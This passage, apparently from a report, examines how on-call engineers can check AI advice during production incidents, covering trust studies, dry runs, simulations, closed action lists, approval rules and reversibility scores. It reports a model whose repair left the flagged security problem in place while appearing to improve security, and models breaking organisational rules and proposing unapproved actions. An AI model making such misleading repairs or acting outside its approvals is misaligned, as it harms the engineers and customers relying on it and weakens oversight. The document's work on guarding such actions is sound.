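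People's opinions of advice can also differ from how they act on it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 intensive-care doctors an AI's exact doses for two treatments, sometimes with an explanation. The doses significantly changed what the doctors prescribed. Adding the explanation made no further difference, and how useful a doctor found the explanations was unrelated to how closely that doctor followed the AI. Similarly, engineers who say in interviews that they question every suggested fix may question fewer during a 3 a.m. incident.

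None of the six trusted ARGUS unconditionally, and all said they would let it do more only after seeing it be right many times. That is sensible, but people may adjust their trust too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. If the failure rates stayed the same, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so people undervalued the most reliable tool and bid only 6 cents less for the least reliable one, which was worth 20 cents less. Unlike engineers during an incident, the participants had no time pressure, and their bids may partly reflect doubt about their own ability to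 instruct the tool.

### Allspaw and Long on checking a machine's advice

John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs discussed the same problem in August 2026, in the question-and-answer session that Salter published. A participant asked whether people have to second-guess their colleagues just as much as an AI. Allspaw replied that this depends on one's experience with the colleague, what they said earlier in the incident and how they explain their conclusion. Long compared AI to people who are "often wrong, never in doubt", and said this is usually how it behaves. Long also finds that evaluating an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes far more effort than judging how much to trust a colleague's short remark.

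Long repeated the point, made in a talk at the same event, that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it. The nurse experiment had this result, but Bono's trial shows that a tool that is usually right can still be worth having. Long wants AI limited to read-only access, and would like it to help explain a system's current behaviour, find the right expert and notice who has been working on the incident for too long.

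Neither Allspaw nor Long says whether a read-only tool should recommend a fix, and the effort of checking its output could support either choice. A recommended command is short but may be hard to verify, whereas status information leaves no command to verify but usually takes longer to read. Four of the six engineers in the ARGUS study found its reports too dense to use under stress. One realized during the interview that they always scrolled past the opening sections to read the summary first.

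### Whether tools should recommend fixes

Senja and colleagues argue that tools should diagnose by default and propose commands only where a company has separately authorized this. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts used it mainly to make sense of what they were seeing and to gather context, which is consistent with diagnosing by default.

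A diagnosis alone can save a lot of work. *DrP* (2025) describes a platform at Meta that runs investigations engineers have written in advance as programs. In the cases it reports, the platform cut the on-call engineer's work from between four and 20 steps to one, which was reading the results. Reading counts as one step however long the results are, and the repair is not counted.

The first argument for recommending fixes is that engineers who have a diagnosis must still turn it into a fix. Someone paged for the second time that night at 4:30 a.m. may understand that version 2.4.0 leaks connections and still mistype the rollback or choose the wrong environment. Withholding a correct command then prolongs the outage and adds a chance of human error. Newcomers would suffer most because, although they gained the most from ARGUS's diagnoses, they are the least able to turn a diagnosis into a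 command. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, non-experts got almost nothing from a sound model that only described the risk.

Nissist, a Microsoft system that helps with the whole incident response, uses troubleshooting guides to suggest mitigation steps to on-call engineers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a research survey, reports that in user experiments Nissist reduced the time to mitigate simple incidents by 98.93% and hard ones by 94.85%, compared with working manually. The survey doesn't give the number of engineers or describe how the experiments assigned incidents to them. Reductions this large are plausible only if finding and reading the right guide took up most of the manual time, and if the guide was correct.

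In *Diviner*'s data from several thousand real incidents, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third as long when engineers had used the agent as when they had not. But engineers' estimated effort before mitigation was only about 15% lower. One might expect a larger drop in effort if the agent had made mitigation three times as fast, so part of the difference in time probably reflects which incidents people used it on. The paper also warns that the comparison may reflect differences in incidents and staffing.

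As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial that compares status information with directive advice for on-call engineers, or one that measures how they respond to deliberately wrong advice. Google's controlled study compared suggesting causes and checks with making no suggestions. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* compares the same eight engineers before and after a change to their tool, with no separate control group. Drammeh planned a study that would ask engineers to rate advice rather than observe how they act on it.

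Such a trial would need to measure how much less often engineers catch a mistake when it comes as a command. Call this difference *d*. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *s* the minutes a command saves when it is right, and *H* the minutes lost when someone carries out a wrong action. If an uncaught mistake leads to the same wrong action in either form, commands are better on average when

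*a* × *s* > (1 − *a*) × *d* × *H*

Suppose a command saves four minutes compared with status information, engineers catch 80% of mistakes in status information but only 50% of those in commands, and a wrong action loses 30 minutes. Commands are then better than status information if more than 69% of the advice is right. If a wrong action loses five hours, perhaps because it damages stored data, the threshold rises to 96%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a single policy for all fixes is a mistake. A tool that is right nine times out of ten should give the engineer the exact command for a harmless rollback of auth-service. If 2.4.0 has changed the stored data, the tool should report the leak and let the engineer choose the action.

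## Checks before a command is run

An engineer who receives an exact command can check it before running it, and software can do some of the checking before the advice reaches the engineer. Take the full rollback command for auth-service:

`kubectl -n prod set image deployment/auth-service auth-service=registry.example.com/auth-service:2.3.0`

Six checks apply to it, and each lets through errors that another may catch.

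| Check | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Do the names exist? | Version 2.3.1, which the team never released | The same rollback in `prod-eu`, where logins work |
| Is the command well formed? | An invented option such as `--to-version` | A correct command for the wrong service |
| Does a trial run show the expected change? | An undo that would leave 2.4.0 in place | A rollback that works but leaves the database slow |
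| Does the evidence support the diagnosis? | A slow database mistaken for a connection leak | A cause that left no trace in the telemetry |
| Does policy allow the action? | A restart at peak hours that nobody has approved | A permitted action that does not help |
| Can the engineer undo it? | A rollback after 2.4.0 has changed the stored data | A reversible action that wastes ten minutes |

### Names and syntax

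The first two checks take a few seconds. A script can query Kubernetes for a deployment and a container, both called auth-service, and look in the registry for version 2.3.0. The registry may also still contain older versions, such as last spring's 2.1.4, so the script should also confirm from the deployment history that 2.3.0 was running just before 14:23.

*FixItFlow* has a stricter rule for the troubleshooting guides it drafts. A guide may include a command only if the command's exact text appears in engineers' comments on earlier incidents. If a comment mentions a restart but gives no command, the guide must also mention the restart without a command. This rule is part of the model's prompt, so the model can still break it unless a program also searches the comments for each command. The rule would also allow an outdated command and exclude the rollback of auth-service, because nobody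 has gone back to 2.3.0 before. It therefore suits guides better than advice during an incident, where commands need new values.

The engineer can check the syntax by adding `--dry-run=server -o yaml` to the command. Kubernetes then validates the change and prints the resulting configuration without saving it.

A syntax check can't show whether a change fixes the problem. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, asked three models to repair 70 configuration files in which a scanner had found a security problem. Every repair was syntactically valid, but only 32% to 50% of first attempts removed the problem without creating another. In one file, the scanner had flagged an unencrypted disk, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unencrypted and instead stopped the server from getting a public internet address. A hurried reviewer might well approve that change because it looks like a security improvement.

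When the models were given the scanner's results for their repair and up to two more attempts, the success rate rose to between 68% and 92%. The low figures apparently come from files for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, because the commercial models repaired Kubernetes files almost perfectly. The method also depends on a scanner that can test the repair immediately. During an incident, the nearest equivalent is the graph of failed logins, which can't show a command's effect until someone has run it.

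### Trial runs

A dry run also shows what a command would change. For the full rollback command, the only difference should be 2.3.0 in place of 2.4.0. The dry run is more useful for the shorter `rollout undo`, which might only reverse a colleague's later edit to a setting. In that case, the output will still contain 2.4.0.

A dry run starts no programs, so it cannot show whether logins would recover, but a simulation might. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu et al., 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that carries out some repairs itself. It builds a simplified copy of the application in which stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of telemetry. It then applies the proposed action to the copy and calculates how the effects spread over the next simulated minute. It counts a service as harmed if the service's error rate rises by more than five percentage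 points or its slowest requests take over 50% longer.

The experiment introduced five kinds of fault into a test application, 100 times each. When a model's actions ran directly, 25.6% of the services that had been healthy got worse. Limiting the model to five types of action lowered this to 14.2%, and adding the simulation and human review of risky actions lowered it to 5.2%. The share of runs in which the application recovered rose from 64% to 78% and then to 87.4%. The simulation took about eight seconds, and 35% of actions went to a person for review.

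Cai and colleagues report that removing the review step reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, but also that sending fewer actions to review raised it to as much as 94%. These results are hard to reconcile. The simulation's stand-ins contain none of the real code, so they could not show whether auth-service 2.3.0 can read the stored data. The simulation tests for harm, so rolling back a healthy payment service might look safe. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action on the wrong service can pass.

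Rolling back one of auth-service's eight servers first would be more informative, if the team's tools allow it. Bilal and colleagues list staged changes like this, with conditions for reversing them, among the safeguards a system needs before it changes production. If logins recover on that server and keep failing on the other seven, 2.4.0 is probably at fault. If they fail there too, the engineer should suspect the database. Restarting a server closes leaked connections whichever version it runs, so the engineer has to wait long enough for a leak to reappear, or restart a second server on 2.4.0 for comparison. The trial does not protect the data, since even one server on 2.3.0 writes to the shared database.

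### Evidence that an engineer can confirm

A model's report can also make its diagnosis easier to check. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system of that name used at Huawei. Half an hour of an incident there can produce over two million log lines, far more than the language model can take in, so ordinary programs do most of the analysis. They sort a sample of the lines into failures and successes and compare how often each value occurs in the two groups. They list a value as evidence if it occurs in more than 1% of the failures and is more than three times as common there as among the successes. The model receives this list, with the strongest evidence first, and writes a ranked set of hypotheses.

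The report's evidence section shows the figures exactly as the programs calculated them. One entry is a server address that appears in 15.3% of the failures and 0.0% of the successes. An engineer can repeat the count in the log database in under 30 seconds.

In the paper's example, one version of a client program occurs in 26.5% of the failures and none of the successes. The model's summary describes that version as "responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the count confirms only the percentage, not the cause. If everyone using that version happened to connect to a group of broken servers, the servers would be to blame.

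For auth-service, the comparison could miss the faulty version because every server runs 2.4.0, so it appears in all the failures and all the successes. If 2.4.0 had reached only half the servers, and 89% of logins failed there compared with 1% on the others, it would appear in 99% of the failures and 10% of the successes. Rolling back a single server creates this kind of contrast.

Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues tested Log-Insight on 11 past incidents whose causes Huawei's engineers had already established, running it ten times on each. A run scores 1 if the right cause is the first hypothesis, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on, or 0 if it is missing. The average score was 0.790, and the right cause was missing in four of the 110 runs. A run took 27 seconds on average. On three of the incidents, the researchers also tested the model with typical log lines but without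 the statistics. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the full system, and the gap was widest for the largest set of logs.

In two of the four misses, the logs had so many columns that describing them left too little room in the prompt for the comparison. In the other two, the programs had found the right value, but the model gave a different explanation. An engineer could have noticed this second kind of mistake by reading the evidence section, where the right value should still have appeared.

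Eleven incidents from one company are a small sample. Another language model scored the runs, although a human expert agreed with it on over 90% of the runs they both scored. Engineers at Huawei told the researchers they were willing to use the system because they could verify its figures. The paper does not give the number of engineers or measure whether they rejected more wrong diagnoses.

### Alternatives and uncertainty

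*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also shows the evidence against its diagnosis. The system splits each hypothesis into claims and uses specialized model calls to judge whether the data support or contradict each one. Its report gives the leading explanation, the alternatives, any conflicting or missing evidence, and the next check to make. For auth-service, it might list a leak in 2.4.0 first and a slow database second, and recommend counting the idle connections. It also labels the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled.

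The researchers compared JustDiag with a version of the same system that lacked these features, on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. GPT-5.4 graded the results against engineers' own accounts of the incidents. With the features, the average grade rose from 51.0 to 57.7 for the diagnosis and from 44.0 to 50.5 for the record of the investigation. The average run time also rose, from 316 to 457 seconds.

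In one incident, a flood of connections had overwhelmed a server. A simpler version of JustDiag identified the disk as the cause and marked the case as resolved. The full version identified the flood of connections as the more likely cause, kept the disk as an alternative and marked the case as stalled because one more check was needed to decide between them. This answer was more useful to an engineer, even though it left the case open.

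The engineers attributed another incident to a burst of traffic, but JustDiag attributed it to disk writes, found no important conflicts and marked the case as resolved. "Resolved" therefore means only that the system's own argument reached a clear conclusion, and an engineer could misread it just as they could misread ARGUS's confidence label.

It is also unclear whether considering alternatives improves the diagnosis. When Bi and colleagues removed the competition between JustDiag's hypotheses in a test on ten incidents, the grade for the diagnosis rose from 53.6 to 55.8, a difference well within what chance could produce. Showing the alternatives may be useful mainly because an engineer can use them to object to the diagnosis.

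### Closed lists of actions

Even if the diagnosis is right, the engineer may not be allowed to carry out the recommended action. A program can enforce rules about permitted actions more easily if the model chooses from a closed list of actions instead of writing commands. Two papers from 2026 test this approach in security incidents, in which a team responds to an attack, so their results may apply only partly to service failures.

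*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model chooses among six actions, such as blocking an internet address, ending a process or disabling a user's account. The model supplies only the action and its arguments, for example the address to block. A program checks that the action is on the list and that each argument has the right form. It then inserts the arguments into a prewritten command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters.

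The researchers simulated three kinds of attack and collected 41 actions the model recommended, none of which they carried out. In 36 cases, the model correctly chose to block the attacker's address. In one, it chose to end a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the program would have rejected that argument. In the other four, an attacker was misusing a valid account, and the model chose to block an address when the right action was to disable the account.

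Those four commands would have passed every check. The paper counts this failure as contained because the model stayed within the list. The list did keep the model from doing anything worse, but the account would have remained usable, and the attacker could have come back from another address.

A closed list of actions for auth-service might include rollback, restart and extra capacity. The model would return "roll back, auth-service, prod, 2.3.0", and a program would write the command. The model could no longer invent an option, and the program could check the deployment history and reject 2.3.1. The program would still accept "roll back, payment-service, prod, 1.0.0" if the payment service had once run that version. The list also excludes any remedy nobody thought of in advance.

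In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that choose from a list of actions also follow an organization's rules. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned responses to 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team, using a list of five actions. The final plans contained no action outside the list, but a rule-checking program removed 466 actions that required an approval nobody had recorded. Of these, 431 would have put a machine back into service and 35 would have disconnected one from the network.

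Each model made one set of plans without the rules in its prompt and one with them.

| Share of plans that broke a rule | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Adding the rules made Claude much worse and GPT-5.2 only slightly better, while the program outside the model behaved the same way with both. A company that needs a rule enforced should therefore put it in such a program.

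Barbieri and colleagues also report that removing the actions never eliminated a step from a plan that the human analysts had taken. For the 431 restorations, this was inevitable because the analysts' records contained no restorations. In a production incident, removing an unapproved action could do harm. If a rollback of auth-service needs approval, the engineer should see the command and the name of the person who can approve it. SOCpilot has a setting that refers such actions to a person, but the main results come from removing them.

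### Undoing the action

Rerunning the command with 2.4.0 restores the newer version, but it does not recover requests that failed during the restart or repair records that 2.3.0 wrote in an older format.

Cai and colleagues turn reversibility into a score that decides whether GuardedAct may act without a person:

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the predicted harm to other services, and *B*max is the largest predicted harm among the actions considered. *r*, between 0 and 1, reflects how easily someone can reverse that type of action. The researchers set it at 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart, based on 30 past recoveries. An action runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6.

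Under this rule, a configuration rollback will always run without review, however much harm the simulation predicts. *B* / *B*max cannot be greater than 1, so the rollback's score is always at least 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The rule also gives every action of the same type the same fixed value. Most rollbacks are easy to reverse, but one that follows a change to the stored data may not be. Before running the command, the engineer should check whether any changes in 2.4.0 affect the database.

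### Comparing several candidate actions

A model can also propose several actions and compare their likely results. Two papers by the same researchers do this for security incidents: Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, and Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*. Both define a hallucination by its effect on the recovery. In the 2026 version, an action is hallucinated if

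E[time remaining after the action] ≥ E[time remaining before the action]

where E means the expected value, assuming that the best possible actions follow. The 2025 version covers only actions that make no difference, while the newer one also covers those that make matters worse.

Under this definition, rolling back a healthy payment service is a hallucination even though every name in the command is real. This definition is closer to what an engineer cares about than one based on whether the model invented a detail. However, it leaves out the time the action itself takes. An action that takes ten minutes and shortens the remaining work by one minute is not a hallucination, yet it prolongs the outage by nine minutes.

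Nobody knows the true time remaining during an incident, so both methods have the model predict it. At each step, the model proposes three actions. In the 2025 method, it then simulates the rest of the recovery several times for each action, and the program chooses the action with the fewest predicted steps on average. The 2026 method also measures how far the three predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−(β / *N*) × Σ(*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²)

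*T*ᵢ is the predicted number of steps remaining after action *i*, *T̄* is the average of the predictions, *N* is 3 and β is 0.9. If the consistency is 0.9 or lower, the method makes no recommendation. Suppose the candidates for auth-service are a rollback, a restart and a larger connection pool, with predictions of 4, 4 and 5 steps. The consistency is exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the engineer gets no recommendation yet. When the predictions are whole numbers, any disagreement between them prevents a recommendation.

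The method then collects feedback on the action it would have chosen, for example by trying that action in a copy of the system or asking an expert. The model reads the feedback and proposes three new actions.

Agreement between predictions is not evidence that they are right. The three candidates could contradict one another and still have the same predicted time, which gives a perfect consistency of 1. A model could also make the same mistake three times. For example, Claude repeatedly misread the lost cache at Anthropic, and that mistake might lead it to recommend adding servers all three times.

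Hammar and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 using 100 cases in which the method's preferred action was a hallucination. They prove that at most 5% of such actions will get through, provided that new cases resemble those 100. The share of recommendations that are hallucinations can still be higher than 5%. For example, if 30 of 100 preferred actions are hallucinations, about 1.5 of them get through. If only ten of the 70 good actions also get through, about 13% of the recommendations are hallucinations.

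The researchers tested both methods on 25 incidents from public datasets, using a small model they had trained for this task.

| Method | Average number of actions to recover |
|---|---|
| 2025 method without the comparison of candidates | 20.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models | 16.21 |
| 2025 method | 13.46 |
| 2026 method | 12.02 |

Comparing candidates clearly helped the small model. Declining to recommend an action when the predictions disagreed also helped. Without that step, hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. But the table counts actions rather than minutes and leaves out the time spent on feedback. The 2026 method needed an average of 2.24 rounds of feedback, 1.13 of them unnecessary, and saved 1.44 actions compared with the 2025 method. If a round of feedback takes as long as an action, the newer method is slower. The three larger models received no feedback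 and are far behind the models of late 2026. In the 2025 paper, Hammar and colleagues still recommend that a person validate most actions before anyone carries them out.

### When a check is worth its time

Every check that delays the command prolongs the outage if the advice is right. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *d* the share of errors the check catches, *H* the minutes lost to an uncaught error, and *c* the minutes the check takes.

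An engineer who runs the command at once loses (1 − *p*) × *H* minutes to errors on average. An engineer who checks first always loses *c* minutes and still misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, for an average loss of *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *H*. The second loss is smaller if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *H*

This is the earlier rule for testing a diagnosis before a rollback, adjusted for a test that can miss errors.

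Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time, the check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour. The check is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. If the advice is right 97% of the time, the limit falls to 1.44 minutes. These numbers are invented, and a team would have to estimate its own from past incidents.

A dry run or a 30-second count in the logs is well within both limits. JustDiag's extra features added 141 seconds to the average run. Nobody has measured what share of errors they catch, but if it were 80%, the added time would be worthwhile at 90% but not at 97%. A check adds less delay if software runs it while the engineer is still reading the alert.

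Each further check is worth less because fewer errors remain. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the first check catches 8 of them, 2 of the remaining 92 are wrong, or 2.2%. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining errors is then worth only about one minute, and it is worth nothing if it looks for the same errors as the first. After confirming that every name in the command exists, the engineer should therefore look at the evidence for the diagnosis instead of checking the names again.

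The formula also assumes that a check never rejects good advice. If the check rejects 5% of correct recommendations, and each rejection adds ten minutes, the limit of 4.8 minutes falls by 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 minutes, to 4.35.

Irreversible actions need a stricter rule. Suppose a wrong rollback would damage stored data that takes three days (4,320 minutes) to restore. With the first set of numbers, the formula would justify almost six hours of checking, which is absurd while customers cannot log in. Even after the check, the remaining 2.2% chance of error means an average loss of 94 minutes. The engineer can use the formula to decide whether to check, but a command that passes the check may still be too risky to run.

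If the data has no backup, the loss may be permanent, and time saved in other incidents cannot make up for it. The engineer should then look for a way to avoid the risk, such as switching off the feature that leaks connections. If the rollback is the only option, someone should first copy the data and confirm that the copy can be restored, and a second person should approve the command, even if the model has been reliable so far.
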